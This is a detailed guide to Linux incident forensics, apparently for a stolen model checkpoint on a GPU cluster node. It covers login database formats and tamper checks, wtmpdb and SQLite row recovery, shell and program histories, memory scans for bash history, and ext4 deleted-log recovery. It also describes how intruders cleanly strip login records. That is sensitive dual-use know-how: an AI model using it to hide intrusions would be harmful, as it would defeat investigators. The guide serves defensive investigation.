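Mishra and Sekar found that, under heavy load, auditd's records typically reached the disk 1 to 10 seconds late. The three fastest of the 15 recent exploits they considered gained root and killed the logging program within 8 to 15 milliseconds. The records of the break-in may therefore never reach `audit.log`, even if the audit rules were correct and nobody edited the file. Some may still be in the memory image, in the kernel's queue or auditd's buffers. Searching the image for `audit(17731962` finds any surviving text from the 100-second window that includes the example event.

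## Login records and their new database formats

If the audit records of a break-in never reached the disk, the login databases may still show who was on the node. The traditional databases are four files of fixed-size binary records. This format makes them easy to edit, but it also makes many edits easy to detect.

| File | Contents | Main writers |
|---|---|---|
| `/run/utmp` | One slot per terminal, for current sessions | sshd, `login`, terminal programs such as screen |
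| `/var/log/wtmp` | Logins, logouts and boots, oldest first | sshd, `login`, systemd (boots and shutdowns) |
| `/var/log/btmp` | Failed passwords | sshd, `login`, `su` |
| `/var/log/lastlog` | Each user's latest login | sshd, or a PAM module |

The number of entries in `utmp` can exceed the number of logins. openSUSE MicroOS's *Y2038* (2023) gives the example of a desktop user who opens five terminal windows and then appears as six users. When an SSH session ends, its entry loses the user name but keeps the process ID and records the logout time. On a running server, `utmp` can therefore confirm a logout missing from `wtmp`, until someone else gets the same terminal.

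Deleting `wtmp` turns off recording, because the programs that write to the file never create it, according to the manual page *utmp(5)*. systemd normally recreates it at the next boot, so the new file lacks both the deleted records and any logins between the deletion and that boot.

### Sessions without a terminal

sshd writes an entry to `utmp` and `wtmp` only for a session with a terminal. Both files therefore miss scp transfers, commands passed directly to `ssh`, and connections that only forward a port. The investigator can confirm this on a healthy node by running `ssh node true` and then `ssh -t node true`, which requests a terminal. Only the second should appear in the output of `last`. Scheduler jobs, cron jobs and shells opened inside containers don't normally appear there either.

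`lastlog` can record a session that `wtmp` misses. sshd opens a PAM session for every login, with or without a terminal, and on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 and 9 this normally runs a PAM module that updates `lastlog`. If an intruder only copied a checkpoint with scp, the login time in `lastlog` may be the only trace in these four files.

### The layout of a record

On 64-bit x86, each record in `utmp`, `wtmp` and `btmp` is 384 bytes long, so a `wtmp` file of 96,000 bytes holds 250 records.

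| Byte | Length | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Type: 2 for a boot, 7 for a login, 8 for a logout |
| 4 | 4 | Process ID |
| 8 | 32 | Terminal, such as `pts/2` |
| 40 | 4 | Short terminal ID |
| 44 | 32 | User name |
| 76 | 256 | Remote host, or kernel version for a boot |
| 332 | 4 | Exit status |
| 336 | 4 | Session number |
| 340 | 8 | Time: seconds, then microseconds |
| 348 | 16 | Remote address as a number |
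| 364 | 20 | Unused |

On 64-bit Arm, which includes nodes with NVIDIA's Grace processors, the session number and the time take more space, so each record is 400 bytes long. A 96,000-byte file holds a whole number of records in either format, so the investigator needs to know the node's architecture before running any of the checks below.

A `lastlog` slot on x86 has 292 bytes: four for the time, 32 for the terminal and 256 for the host. It contains no user name, because its position gives the user ID. Alice's slot, for user ID 1000, starts at byte 292,000, and the slot for user ID 1001 starts at byte 292,292. This command prints alice's:

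`dd if=/mnt/evidence/var/log/lastlog bs=292 skip=1000 count=1 status=none | xxd`

If the latest login was at 02:14:00 UTC on March 11, 2026, the first four bytes are `e8 cf b0 69`, the number of seconds since 1970 with the lowest byte first.

Clusters often take their accounts from a central directory that assigns user IDs above a billion. A login by the user with ID 1,200,001,001 makes `lastlog` appear to be 350 gigabytes long, although it occupies only a few disk blocks. The investigator should copy the file with a tool that preserves the empty ranges, such as `tar --sparse`.

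### Checking for edits

`last` pairs logins with logouts and prints the newest first, which can hide irregularities. `utmpdump` prints every record in the order of the file:

`utmpdump /mnt/evidence/var/log/wtmp`

Suppose it shows these records, here simplified and numbered from 0:

| Record | Type | Terminal | User | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 8 | pts/4 | | 01:58:12 |
| 186 | 0 | | | (zero) |
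| 187 | 7 | pts/5 | bob | 02:26:40 |
| 192 | 8 | pts/2 | | 02:52:09 |

Record 186, at byte 71,424, is blank. The last record shows a logout from `pts/2`, but no earlier record shows a login on that terminal. Someone probably blanked the record of a login between 01:58 and 02:26. This fits the systemd journal, which shows an SSH login as alice at 02:14, and the audit record of the checkpoint copy, which lists `pts/2`.

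A **blank record** is hard to produce by accident, because even a logout record has a type, a terminal and a time. The main innocent cause is a power cut after the file system has extended the file but before the new data reaches the disk. In that case, the next record should be a boot record.

If the file's size isn't a multiple of 384 bytes, someone may have cut it carelessly, but a full disk or a crash during a write has the same effect. The odd size lasts only until the next record is added, because the standard C library first removes any incomplete record at the end of the file. If the fault is in the middle of the file, every later field stays in the wrong position.

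**Out-of-order timestamps** often come from a clock correction, especially just after a boot. A correction shifts all the records that follow, whereas an edit usually changes only one or two. The format has record types for clock changes, but modern time services rarely write them, so investigators look for the correction in the systemd journal.

A **logout without a login** is normal near the start of the file, because log rotation may have left the login in `wtmp.1`. A **login without a logout** usually means the session was still open or the node crashed. On machines with a graphical login screen, it can also come from a bug. Red Hat's *gdm creates dangling wtmp records* describes an extra login record on the terminal `seat0` that never gets a logout.

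**`lastlog` and `wtmp` may show different last login times.** If `lastlog` has the later time, someone may have removed a record from `wtmp`, or the session may have had no terminal. If `wtmp` has the later time, someone may have restored or edited `lastlog`, or the site may have used `LASTLOG_UID_MAX` to stop updates for user IDs above a limit. A blank `lastlog` slot for an active user suggests that someone cleared it, but it may also have been blank since the account was created, because `useradd` clears the slot when it reuses an ID.

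None of these checks finds a login record that an intruder removed cleanly, along with its logout. The intruders that Unit 42 described removed records this way by converting `wtmp` to text and back. The text format of `utmpdump` has no column for the session number, so that field is zero in every record of a converted file. On many systems, systemd's records for the server's own consoles normally have a nonzero session number. An investigator can check a healthy node to see whether the suspect server's records should have one too.

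If the original `wtmp` is in unallocated space, the investigator can carve it by searching for the bytes `07 00 00 00`, followed four bytes later by `pts/`. Most records can be read separately, but some continue in the next disk block because each 4,096-byte block holds 10⅔ records.

### The change for the year 2038

These records store time as a 32-bit number of seconds, which runs out at 03:14:07 UTC on January 19, 2038. *Switch from wtmp to Y2038 safe wtmpdb* (Kukuk, 2023) explains that the GNU C library uses this short format even on 64-bit x86 so that 32-bit programs can share the files, and that changing it would break existing software. Kukuk, a developer at SUSE, wrote *wtmpdb* to replace `wtmp` and *lastlog2* to replace `lastlog`. Both use SQLite, a library that stores a whole database in one file. systemd-logind, which tracks sessions, takes over the role of `utmp`, but none of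 these tools replaces `btmp`.

| Release | Logins and logouts | Latest logins |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 | `/var/log/wtmp.db`, at first `/var/lib/wtmpdb/wtmp.db` | `/var/lib/lastlog/lastlog2.db` |
| Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04 | `wtmp` | `lastlog` |
| Ubuntu 26.04 | `/var/log/wtmp.db`, if the module is installed | `lastlog2.db`, if the module is installed |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | `/var/lib/wtmpdb/wtmp.db` | `lastlog2.db` |
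| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 to 10 | `wtmp` | `lastlog` |

openSUSE moved first. Kukuk (2023), in *Y2038*, announced that Tumbleweed and MicroOS would no longer create the old files, though existing copies stay on disk. In openSUSE Leap 16, according to the forum thread *Leap 16*, `last` reads wtmpdb, and `lastb`, the command for failed logins, is no longer available.

Red Hat chose a smaller change. Its issue tracker entry *glibc* describes treating the same 32 bits as an unsigned number in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, which postpones the problem to 2106. Fedora has gone further with `lastlog`. *Migrate to lastlog2* (2025) describes how Fedora 43 replaces the file and converts the old data.

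On Ubuntu 26.04, the investigator has to check whether the *pam_wtmpdb* package is installed. Ubuntu's manual page for it gives `/var/log/wtmp.db` as the location of the login database. A user reported that `who` printed nothing on a freshly installed server. Fabulous (2026), a commenter on Ubuntu's bug tracker, attributed this to systemd dropping `utmp`. On such a system, empty output from `who` is not a sign of an intruder.

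#### Debian 13 in detail

Chris Hofstaedtler warned in *Bug#1083102* that `last`, `lastb` and `lastlog` had disappeared from Debian 13's basic tools. The replacements are in separate packages, so a server may not have them. Their PAM modules are only recommended, so a minimal installation may also have no `lastlog2.db`.

Debian 13 originally kept the main database in `/var/lib/wtmpdb`. An October 2025 update, Debian's *wtmpdb 0.73.0 3+deb13u1.debdiff* (2025), moves it to `/var/log/wtmp.db` and leaves a symbolic link at the old location. The update doesn't merge the records if both locations already contain some, so the investigator should collect both. It also starts a new file each year and keeps four old ones. Before that, rotation was off by default, but an administrator who turned it on would have files with names like `wtmp_20250601.db` beside the main one.

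*wtmpdb in Debian* (Bower, 2025) describes how the `wtmpdb` package imports the old `wtmp` when first installed. The package doesn't import rotated files such as `wtmp.1`. According to Debian's notes for a later version, it also skips the import if the new database already has records, for example from an SSH login during the upgrade. The old file can therefore contain the only copy of some logins and a second copy of others. An intruder who edits the new database may overlook the old file. In 2024, Vincent Lefèvre pointed out on a Debian mailing list that some programs were still writing to the old `wtmp`. The new `last` can't read that format, but `utmpdump` or an older `last` on the analysis machine can.

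The two databases get their SSH records by different routes. sshd writes directly to `wtmp.db` because a PAM module wouldn't have the terminal's name, and the wtmpdb module skips SSH logins to avoid duplicates. If the SSH server lacks wtmpdb support, neither it nor the module records the login in `wtmp.db`. lastlog2 uses its own PAM module, *pam_lastlog2(8)*, which also runs for sessions without a terminal. An scp transfer on Debian 13 should therefore update `lastlog2.db` but not `wtmp.db`.

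wtmpdb also records some events that `wtmp` normally doesn't. A Debian user's message from April 2025 shows a root session started with `su`, which `loginctl`, the command for systemd-logind's sessions, doesn't list.

### Checking wtmp.db

The database has one row per session, not separate records for login and logout. The investigator should copy it together with any file of the same name that ends in `-journal` or `-wal`, and open only a second copy, because SQLite may complete or undo an unfinished change when it opens a database. This command lists the sessions in the order of their row numbers:

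`sqlite3 copy/wtmp.db "SELECT ID, User, datetime(Login/1000000,'unixepoch'), TTY, RemoteHost, Service FROM wtmp ORDER BY ID"`

SQLite gives each new row the highest existing number plus one. If row 412 records a login at 01:57 and the next row, 414, records one at 02:26, someone deleted the row for a login between those times. If the deleted row was the newest, the next login reuses its number and no gap remains.

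Rotation with wtmpdb's own command can also leave gaps in the row numbers, because it removes rows by login time. If the clock was years behind during a boot, a session from that boot looks old, and the next rotation removes its row from the middle of the sequence. The row should then be in the rotated file, but with a new number.

Deleting a row while the session is still open can cause an error at logout. The wtmpdb library looks for the newest open row with the session's terminal name and returns `Open entry for tty ... not found` if there is none (Kukuk, 2025). The program that called the library may log this text, so investigators can search for it in the systemd journal. If an earlier session on the same terminal crashed and still has no logout time, the library finds that row instead. The old session then gets the new logout time and seems to have lasted for days or weeks.

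### Recovering deleted rows

SQLite divides its file into pages, normally of 4,096 bytes. Deleting a row marks its space as free, and once a page is empty, it goes on a list of free pages. In SQLite's own default configuration, most of the old content stays until new data overwrites it. The article *Secure delete in SQLite* demonstrates this with a test word that remains in the file after deletion.

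On Debian 13, the same search will probably find nothing because Debian builds its SQLite library with `SQLITE_SECURE_DELETE`, which overwrites deleted rows with zeros. Ubuntu does the same. The search is still worth running, since an intruder's tool may contain its own copy of SQLite without this option. On other distributions, running `sqlite3 :memory: 'PRAGMA secure_delete;'` on a healthy node prints 1 if the option is on.

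**The rollback journal** is a more promising source of deleted rows. wtmpdb and lastlog2 both use SQLite's default method for surviving a crash. Before changing a page, SQLite copies the original to a file such as `wtmp.db-journal`, then deletes this file when the change is complete. SQLite overwrites deleted rows with zeros only in the database, so the journal's copy of the original page, including the complete row, is left in unallocated space.

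The investigator can search the disk image for deleted journal files by the eight bytes that begin each one, `d9 d5 05 f9 20 a1 63 d7`. The first saved page normally begins 516 bytes after the start of that sequence. Recovery is most likely if few people have logged in since the deletion, because the next login creates another journal file that may reuse the same disk blocks. Journal files from lastlog2 can contain a user's previous login times, which the database itself replaces.

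A text search also works if the investigator knows how SQLite stores a row. SQLite puts the fields next to each other without separators, so the row for alice's session contains the string `pts/2203.0.113.7`. The name `alice` appears shortly before that string, and the login time in microseconds follows the name. Unlike the systemd journal, SQLite stores the highest byte first, so 02:14:00 on March 11, 2026 is stored as `00 06 4c b6 30 65 ca 00`.

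**The write-ahead log** exists only if an administrator has switched the database to write-ahead logging. *lastlog2(8)* recommends this mode for servers with frequent SSH logins, and the database then stays in it permanently. SQLite adds new versions of pages to a file ending in `-wal` and later copies them to the database during a checkpoint. *Secure delete in SQLite* reports tests in which the deleted word was still in both files before the checkpoint and in the write-ahead log afterward, even with the secure-delete option on.

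But SQLite also deletes the `-wal` file when the last program closes the database. wtmpdb and lastlog2 normally open the database only for the moment of a login or logout, so the `-wal` file survives mainly after a crash. Otherwise the investigator has to carve it from unallocated space by searching for its first four bytes, `37 7f 06 82` or `37 7f 06 83`. Deleted files of either kind are unlikely to survive TRIM.

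### Other witnesses of a login

Several programs save login state for their own use, and an intruder who cleans the login databases may overlook these records. Most of them are in `/run`, which is held in memory, so the investigator has to copy them before the server loses power.

systemd-logind keeps a small text file for each open session in `/run/systemd/sessions`. The file is usually named after the audit session number, so alice's is `57`. It contains the user, the remote host, the start time and the process ID of the session's first process, and it exists even if the session has no terminal. It disappears soon after the session ends. A file in `/var/lib/systemd/linger` survives a reboot. It means that someone allowed a user's background services to keep running after logout, which would suit a long transfer. Slurm clusters often turn off the PAM module that registers sessions because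 it conflicts with Slurm's own, so missing session files may be normal there.

**Failed-login counters** come from the PAM module `pam_faillock`, if enabled. For a user named `alice`, `/run/faillock/alice` holds the time and source of recent failures, and `faillock --dir` can read a copied directory. A successful login normally empties the file, so an empty file's modification time can show when someone last logged in to the account, even if `btmp` is gone.

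sudo stores the time of a user's last password check in `/run/sudo/ts`, so that it doesn't ask again for a few minutes. The times inside the file count from the last boot, but the file's own modification time is an ordinary date. Commands that need no password don't update it. Current Ubuntu releases use a rewritten version, sudo-rs, which has its own directory, `/run/sudo-rs/ts`.

The **home directory** can show the first login as well as recent ones. If PAM creates home directories at login, the directory's birth time is the time of the account's first login on that machine. Ubuntu creates `~/.cache/motd.legal-displayed` at a user's first login with a terminal, and Ubuntu's traditional sudo creates `~/.sudo_as_admin_successful` the first time an administrator uses it. Creating or deleting a file directly in the home directory also updates its modification time.

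sshd reads `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` when someone tries a key, which may update that file's access time. Under `relatime`, the time may belong to the day's first attempt, and that attempt may have failed. On many GPU clusters all the nodes share the home directories over the network. These times then show that someone used the account, but not on which node.

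## Shell history and other traces of typed commands

Login records show that an account was on the server, but not what the person did there. If they typed commands, the shell may have saved them in a history file, and programs such as Python, vim and the SSH client may have kept their own records. These files are patchy because their owner can edit them and because much activity on a server involves no typing.

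### When bash writes its history

According to the GNU Project's *Bash History Facilities*, bash loads `~/.bash_history` into a list in memory when it starts, adds each new command to that list, and writes to the file when it exits. The file therefore lacks commands typed in shells that are still open. On a training cluster, people often leave shells running for weeks in a terminal manager such as tmux.

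Whether bash saves its history also depends on how the shell ends. If an SSH connection drops, bash normally receives a hangup signal and still saves its history, but it cannot do so if someone kills the shell with SIGKILL or the server loses power. A power cut before imaging loses the history of open shells unless the investigator has already captured the memory. Some administrators avoid this loss by setting `PROMPT_COMMAND` to write the history after each command, and *Master Linux Bash History with historyctl, HISTFILE, and Shortcuts* gives an example.

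Several sessions can share one history file, and each normally adds its commands when it exits. If alice has one session from 02:14 to 03:05 and another from 02:20 to 02:40, the second session's commands come first in the file. Without timestamps, the file doesn't show the order in which the commands were typed.

The GNU Project's manual also says that bash overwrites the history file on exit unless the option `histappend` is on. According to bash's source code, this happens only if the session added more commands than the list in memory can hold. The limit is 500 by default, and 1,000 on Ubuntu and Red Hat systems. Usually, then, only a very long session can erase what other sessions wrote. Ubuntu turns `histappend` on for ordinary users.

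After saving the history file, bash trims it to the number of lines set in `HISTFILESIZE`. Recent versions do this by writing a new file and giving it the old name, so it is normal for the file's inode to be much newer than the oldest command in it. The old file is deleted, but an investigator may be able to recover it.

### The same command in three shells

Suppose alice types the command that copies the checkpoint at 02:31:04, three seconds before the audit record of the copy. Depending on the shell and its settings, the history file contains one of these:

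```
bash, default:
sudo cp /weights/step9000.pt /scratch

bash, with timestamps:
#1773196264
sudo cp /weights/step9000.pt /scratch

zsh, extended format:
: 1773196264:412;sudo cp /weights/step9000.pt /scratch

fish:
- cmd: sudo cp /weights/step9000.pt /scratch
  when: 1773196264
  paths:
    - /scratch
```

**bash** writes timestamps to its history file only if the session has the variable `HISTTIMEFORMAT` set. A file can mix timed and untimed entries if some sessions had the variable set and others didn't. An untimed line after a timed one may then be a separate command or the next line of the same command.

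**zsh** saves no history until a configuration file sets the history file's name and size. According to the Zsh manual page, it can write history at exit, after each command, or as soon as the user presses Enter. In the example, the second number means that the command ran for 412 seconds, long enough to copy about 800 gigabytes at 2 GB/s. This number isn't meaningful in shared-history mode, because zsh writes the line before the command finishes and its duration is known (Schaefer, 2023, *Duration not written to history file*).

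zsh also rewrites its file when it grows 20% past the limit, which gives it a new inode. On network storage its default locking can fail and damage the file, so a garbled zsh history on a cluster isn't necessarily a sign of tampering.

**fish** automatically saves commands to `~/.local/share/fish/fish_history` and always includes the time. According to *shellhist-core 0.1.0*, a program that reads these files, the format only resembles YAML, so a standard YAML parser can fail on it. The `paths` list contains arguments that fish recognised as existing files or directories. In this example, the list would omit the checkpoint if alice's account can't look inside `/weights`.

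### Recovering commands from memory

The list in memory exists even if bash never saves it to disk, as *GETTING BASH HISTORIES* points out. Volatility's plugin for finding it is `linux.bash.Bash`. Ligh (2013), in *MoVP II*, explains the method, and the plugin code from the Volatility Foundation (2019) still follows it:

1. The plugin selects processes named `bash`, `sh` or `dash` and reads their *heap*, the memory where a program keeps data it creates while running.
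2. It finds every `#` character there. bash stores each command's time in memory as text like `#1773196264`, even if the history file has no times.
3. It searches the heap for pointers to those characters. A genuine one is at byte 8 of a 24-byte history entry, whose first eight bytes point to the text of the command.
4. It discards entries that are empty, unreadable or have a malformed time, then sorts the rest by time.

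The scan produces a list of process IDs, times and commands. If the history file had no timestamps, bash gives every command it loads the time at which it read the file. A shell that alice started at 02:14:01 may therefore contain hundreds of old commands dated 02:14:01. An analyst who takes those times literally could wrongly attribute a year of someone else's commands to the intruder. Ligh also notes that the scan can't determine the order of commands with the same timestamp.

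#### When the scan fails

The Volatility 3 plugin misses a copy of bash that runs under another name, such as `/tmp/a`. Ligh describes a Volatility 2 option that scans every process, but the Volatility 3 plugin lacks it. Its code also lists only Intel architectures, so it doesn't cover GPU nodes with Arm processors.

If the kernel has moved part of the heap to swap space, the plugin can't read the pointers, and Volatility Foundation's *Source code for volatility3.framework.symbols.linux.extensions.bash* (2019) treats those entries as invalid. Many clusters run without swap and avoid this problem.

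zsh needs a different method because it stores times as numbers, without the `#`. Block and Dewald (2017), in *Linux memory forensics*, examined a zsh process with 142 commands in its history. They located the blocks of memory that hold its history entries and followed the links from one to the next. Each entry contained the start and end time of a command. They wrote a plugin for Rekall, a relative of Volatility that its developers have since abandoned, and published sample output but no recovery rate.

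On a live server, the investigator can read an open shell's history without taking a full memory image. CrowdStrike's *Programs Hacking Programs* describes how to find the history of bash, zsh and tcsh through `/proc/<pid>/maps` and `/proc/<pid>/mem`. For bash, the investigator can use the program file to find where the history list starts and how long it is, and then recover the commands in their original order. The investigator should save the process's memory before analysing it.

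#### After the shell closes or clears its list

After the shell has closed, a text search of free memory may still find individual commands. *Module bash_history*, the documentation of a forensic program, describes searching swap fragments and hibernation images in the same way. CrowdStrike calls reconstruction "almost impossible" once the shell has closed, which is fair for the complete list of commands.

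If someone cleared the list in a shell that is still open, Volatility will probably miss the cleared entries. As Block and Dewald explain, freeing a block of memory leaves most of its content in place but overwrites the beginning with pointers. In a bash history entry, the overwritten part includes the pointer to the command. The command's text is in another block, which typically loses its first 8 or 16 bytes. In the example, the first 16 bytes are `sudo cp /weights`, so a search for `sudo cp` finds nothing, but a search for `step9000` still works.

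#### How much the tools recover

In *A Temporal Study on Memory Forensics Artifacts Extraction*, Arrus, Sanna and colleagues repeatedly captured the memory of a Kali Linux virtual machine with 4 GB of RAM. Volatility recovered between 65% and 85% of its processes. The bash plugin isn't among the Linux plugins they name, so their figures don't measure how many typed commands it finds. But the plugin can't recover a shell's history without first finding the shell's process. Carving also recovered some file fragments that Volatility had missed, which is a good reason to try a text search when the plugin finds nothing.

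### Programs that keep their own records

These files are in the user's home directory unless someone changed the settings:

| Program | File or directory | What an entry supports |
|---|---|---|
| Python prompt | `.python_history` | Someone typed this line |
| IPython and Jupyter | `.ipython/profile_default/history.sqlite` | Someone submitted this code in a dated session |
| vim | `.viminfo` | Someone opened this file or typed this command |
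| less | `.lesshst` or `.local/state/lesshst` | Someone searched for this text |
| Database clients | `.psql_history`, `.mysql_history`, `.sqlite_history` | Someone typed this statement |
| SSH client | `.ssh/known_hosts` | The account contacted this host |
| wget | `.wget-hsts` | The account contacted this website |
| rclone | `.config/rclone/rclone.conf` | Someone set up this destination |
| Google Cloud client | `.config/gcloud/logs` | The account ran this command at this time |
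| AzCopy | `.azcopy` | The program transferred these files, or failed to |

Programs write these records even if the shell keeps no history. *Fish Shell, how to avoid recording commands to history* gives the example of `psql`, the PostgreSQL client, which saves queries even when run from a fish session in private mode. For programs not in the table, Nikkel suggests checking the "FILES" section of the manual page.

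**Jupyter** is especially useful on a GPU node because many researchers work in notebooks, which run Python without an ordinary login to the node. Its standard Python kernel uses the same SQLite database as IPython. By default, it saves the code of each cell as soon as someone runs it, including commands passed to the shell. This query lists them from a copy:

`sqlite3 copy/history.sqlite "SELECT session, start, line, source_raw FROM history JOIN sessions USING (session) ORDER BY session, line"`

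The database records when each session started and ended, but not when individual cells ran. An empty end time means that the kernel was still running or ended abruptly. Unlike wtmpdb, this database never reuses a session number, so a missing number suggests a deleted session, even if that session was the newest when it was deleted. Within a session, the line numbers normally rise by one for each cell.

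IPython saves code before running it, so an entry doesn't show that the code worked. The notebook file may contain the output, and the directory `.ipynb_checkpoints` may hold an older copy of the notebook. If the history database is damaged, which happens on network storage, IPython renames it to include `corrupt`, and the investigator should collect that file too.

**vim** can preserve log lines that an intruder used it to delete. When a user deletes text, vim stores it in a *register* so that they can paste it elsewhere. On exit, vim saves the registers to `.viminfo`, by default up to 50 lines each. If someone deleted three lines from `auth.log` in vim, those lines may still be in root's `.viminfo`. While a file is open, vim also keeps a swap file next to it, which contains the user name, host name and process ID and remains if vim crashes.

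The SSH client adds an entry to **`known_hosts`** when it first accepts a server's key. The forensics blog thelocalh0st calls the file "possible evidence of remote connections". The client adds the entry before the user logs in, so it doesn't show a successful login or a transfer. Entries have no timestamps, but the file's modification time may show when the newest one was added.

On Ubuntu and Debian, the file normally contains hashes instead of host names. The investigator can't read those directly but can test a suspected address:

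`ssh-keygen -F 198.51.100.20 -f copy/known_hosts`

If someone used `ssh-keygen` to remove an entry, the earlier version may survive as `known_hosts.old`.

The transfer tool **rclone**, which copies files to many kinds of cloud storage, keeps no list of transferred files by default. Its configuration file names the destination and often contains credentials. For services like Google Drive, the file also contains an access token, which rclone renews during use, and the token's expiry time. If a token lasts an hour and expires at 03:33, rclone obtained it at about 02:33. But rclone also accepts a destination on the command line, so a missing configuration file doesn't rule out its use.

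AzCopy, Microsoft's tool for Azure storage, gives much stronger evidence because its logs normally contain the result for each file. Amazon's command-line client keeps a history database only if someone turned it on.

### Home directories on shared storage

When home directories are on network storage, these files, such as alice's `.bash_history`, remain after a node is reinstalled or removed. Nightly snapshots of the storage may also contain the version from before someone emptied the file. Root's home directory is usually on the node's own drive, so it is lost when the node is.

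A line in alice's history could come from any node that shares the directory, and bash doesn't record which. A vim swap file does contain the host name. Without a swap file, the investigator has to match the command's time with a session on a particular node.

### How strong this evidence is

An empty or missing shell history is weak evidence of tampering. Scripts, scheduled jobs, scp transfers and commands passed directly to SSH add nothing to it, and neither do administrators who manage servers through automation. Other administrators turn history off to keep passwords out of it.

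The evidence is stronger if the history file shrank. If last night's snapshot contains 2,000 commands and today's file contains 12, normal trimming to a limit of 2,000 can't explain the drop. A drop to exactly 500 may be innocent, because a shell started without the user's settings trims the file to bash's default limit of 500. The investigator should also compare the file with the login records. An account with several long terminal sessions that ended normally should have some history, unless its settings prevent it.

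A recovered line shows what someone entered, but not that it ran. Plaso, a program that builds timelines from forensic evidence, describes each bash history entry as a "command that was executed", which overstates the evidence. The command may have failed, and bash does not record the result. The manual for the fish shell's *history* command describes an option that adds a line without running it, and bash and zsh have equivalents. Anyone who can write to the file can also add a line with a text editor.

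A line in the shell history may also be incomplete. Bash saves it before replacing variables with their values, so `cp $CKPT /scratch` doesn't show which file `$CKPT` referred to. A relative path depends on the working directory, which the investigator has to reconstruct from earlier `cd` commands.

For alice's line, several independent records could fill these gaps:

- **The command ran:** an audit record of the program start, or sudo's message in the systemd journal, which also gives the working directory.
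- **The copy succeeded:** a file named `step9000.pt` on the scratch drive, with the right size and a birth time just after 02:31. If zsh recorded a duration, it should fit the time such a copy takes.
- **The command came from a particular login:** the audit session number in those records, which leads to the source address and key fingerprint. For a command found in memory, the shell's process ID can provide the same link.

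Even a complete match identifies an account and a connection, not the person at the keyboard, since someone may have stolen alice's key.

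## Recovering deleted logs from ext4

If an intruder deleted `auth.log` from an ext4 volume, the investigator can often recover it. ext4 leaves a deleted file's text on the drive but erases the record of where that text was stored. An older copy of the record may survive in the file-system journal for a few minutes to several days. If no copy survives, the investigator has to search free space for the text.

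### What ext4 changes when it deletes a file

ext4 first removes the name from the directory and lowers the link count in the inode to zero. Once no process has the file open, it frees the inode and the data blocks. It marks both as free in *bitmaps*, which hold one bit for each inode and each block, and changes the inode itself:

| Field in the inode | After deletion |
|---|---|
| Size and block count | 0 |
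| Extents | Count set to 0, locations mostly wiped |
| Modification and change time | The moment ext4 freed the file |
| Deletion time | The same moment, in whole seconds |
| Access time, birth time, owner | Unchanged |

*Deleted File Recovery in Ext4* shows most of these changes in hex dumps from before and after a deletion. The data blocks keep their content until another file reuses them or TRIM discards them.

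The deletion time in an inode can be later than the actual deletion. If someone deletes a log on Wednesday but rsyslog keeps it open until Sunday, the recorded time will be Sunday. The modification time of `/var/log` is closer to when the log was deleted, but creating or renaming another file in that directory overwrites it.

A deleted log is easiest to recover if rsyslog still had it open when the investigator cut the power, because ext4 hasn't wiped its extents yet. ext4 keeps a list of such *orphan inodes*. The debugfs program can read the volume without mounting it. Its `orphan_inodes` command prints the list, and its `dump` command copies the file out by inode number. If the list is empty, the latest changes may still be only in the file-system journal, and the log may even appear under its old name.

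#### Why the extents disappear

ext2, the predecessor of ext3 and ext4, left the block locations in a deleted inode, so old recovery guides rely on them. That hasn't worked since ext3 appeared in 2001. Ts'o explains that freeing a large file can change more blocks than fit in one journal transaction. ext4 therefore has to be able to stop halfway, and it wipes each location as it frees the blocks so that the volume is consistent at every stop. Ts'o adds that secrecy was never the purpose, and calls removing the pointers "security theater" because a carving program like PhotoRec can still find the data.

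Deleting a file from ext4 doesn't always wipe the record of where its blocks were. An inode has room for four extents. A log that grew slowly often has more, in which case ext4 stores them in separate *leaf blocks* and keeps only pointers to those blocks in the inode. Bretz (2025), in *After file delete, extent index structure remains unchanged*, reported that on kernel 6.16-rc6 both the pointers and the extents in the leaf blocks survived deletion. *Deleted File Recovery in Ext4* includes hex dumps of a leaf block with its extent count set to zero and its block locations wiped. The outcome may depend on whether ext4 wrote the changed leaf block to disk before freeing it.

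Two debugfs commands show whether a deleted log's extents are intact. `inode_dump -b` prints the 60 bytes where the inode stores its extents, and bytes 16 to 19 hold the number of the first leaf block. `block_dump` then prints that block. If the extents are intact, the investigator doesn't need the file-system journal.

### Whether the name survives

Each directory entry contains an inode number, its own length and a name. ext4 normally hides a deleted entry by adding that entry's length to the length of the one before it. In an example from Oracle's *space management with large directories in ext4*, deleting `file193` increased the previous entry's length from 16 bytes to 32, and the deleted name was still readable in the added 16 bytes.

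Since Linux 5.13, ext4 also fills the gap left by a deleted directory entry with zeros. Rumancik (2021) made this change in the patch *ext4: wipe ext4_dir_entry2 upon file deletion*, in case file names contain sensitive data. *Deleted File Recovery in Ext4* still describes the older behavior.

| Distribution | Standard kernel | Wipes deleted names |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 20.04 | 5.4 | No, unless a later update added the change |
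| Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04 | 5.15 and 6.8 | Yes |
| Debian 11 | 5.10 | No, unless a later update added the change |
| Debian 12 and 13 | 6.1 and 6.12 | Yes |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 | 4.18, with many later changes | Needs a test |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10 | 5.14 and 6.12 | Yes |

The operator can't be sure from the version number whether a kernel has Rumancik's change, because distributions can backport it, as openEuler did. The operator can test a healthy node by creating and deleting a file on a spare volume, unmounting the volume and running `ls -d` in debugfs, which lists deleted entries.

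Rumancik notes that the wiped name may still exist in the file-system journal, in an older copy of the directory block. For `auth.log` with inode number 262,180, the entry there would normally be these 16 bytes:

`24 00 04 00 10 00 08 01 61 75 74 68 2e 6c 6f 67`

The first four bytes of the directory entry are the inode number, lowest byte first. Next come the entry's length (16), the name's length (8), the type (1 for a regular file) and the name. Searching the file-system journal for `auth.log` can therefore recover the inode number, which is required for the remaining recovery steps. If someone emptied the log instead of deleting it, `ls -i` prints the number.

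### How the file-system journal keeps old copies

ext4 writes each change to its metadata twice, first to the file-system journal and later to its final place. The file-system journal is normally a hidden file with inode number 8. *Ext4 Forensics* (2026) gives its default size as 128 MB to 1 GB, and with current tools a volume of 128 GiB or more usually gets 1 GiB.

ext4 groups changes into *transactions*, by default closing one at least every five seconds if anything changed. According to Linux kernel documentation's *Journal (jbd2)*, a transaction consists of these kinds of block:

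| Block | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | 1 | The final disk location of each block copied after it |
| Data | None | An exact copy of a metadata block |
| Revoke | 5 | Blocks whose earlier copies ext4 must not replay |
| Commit | 2 | Marks the transaction as complete and gives the time |

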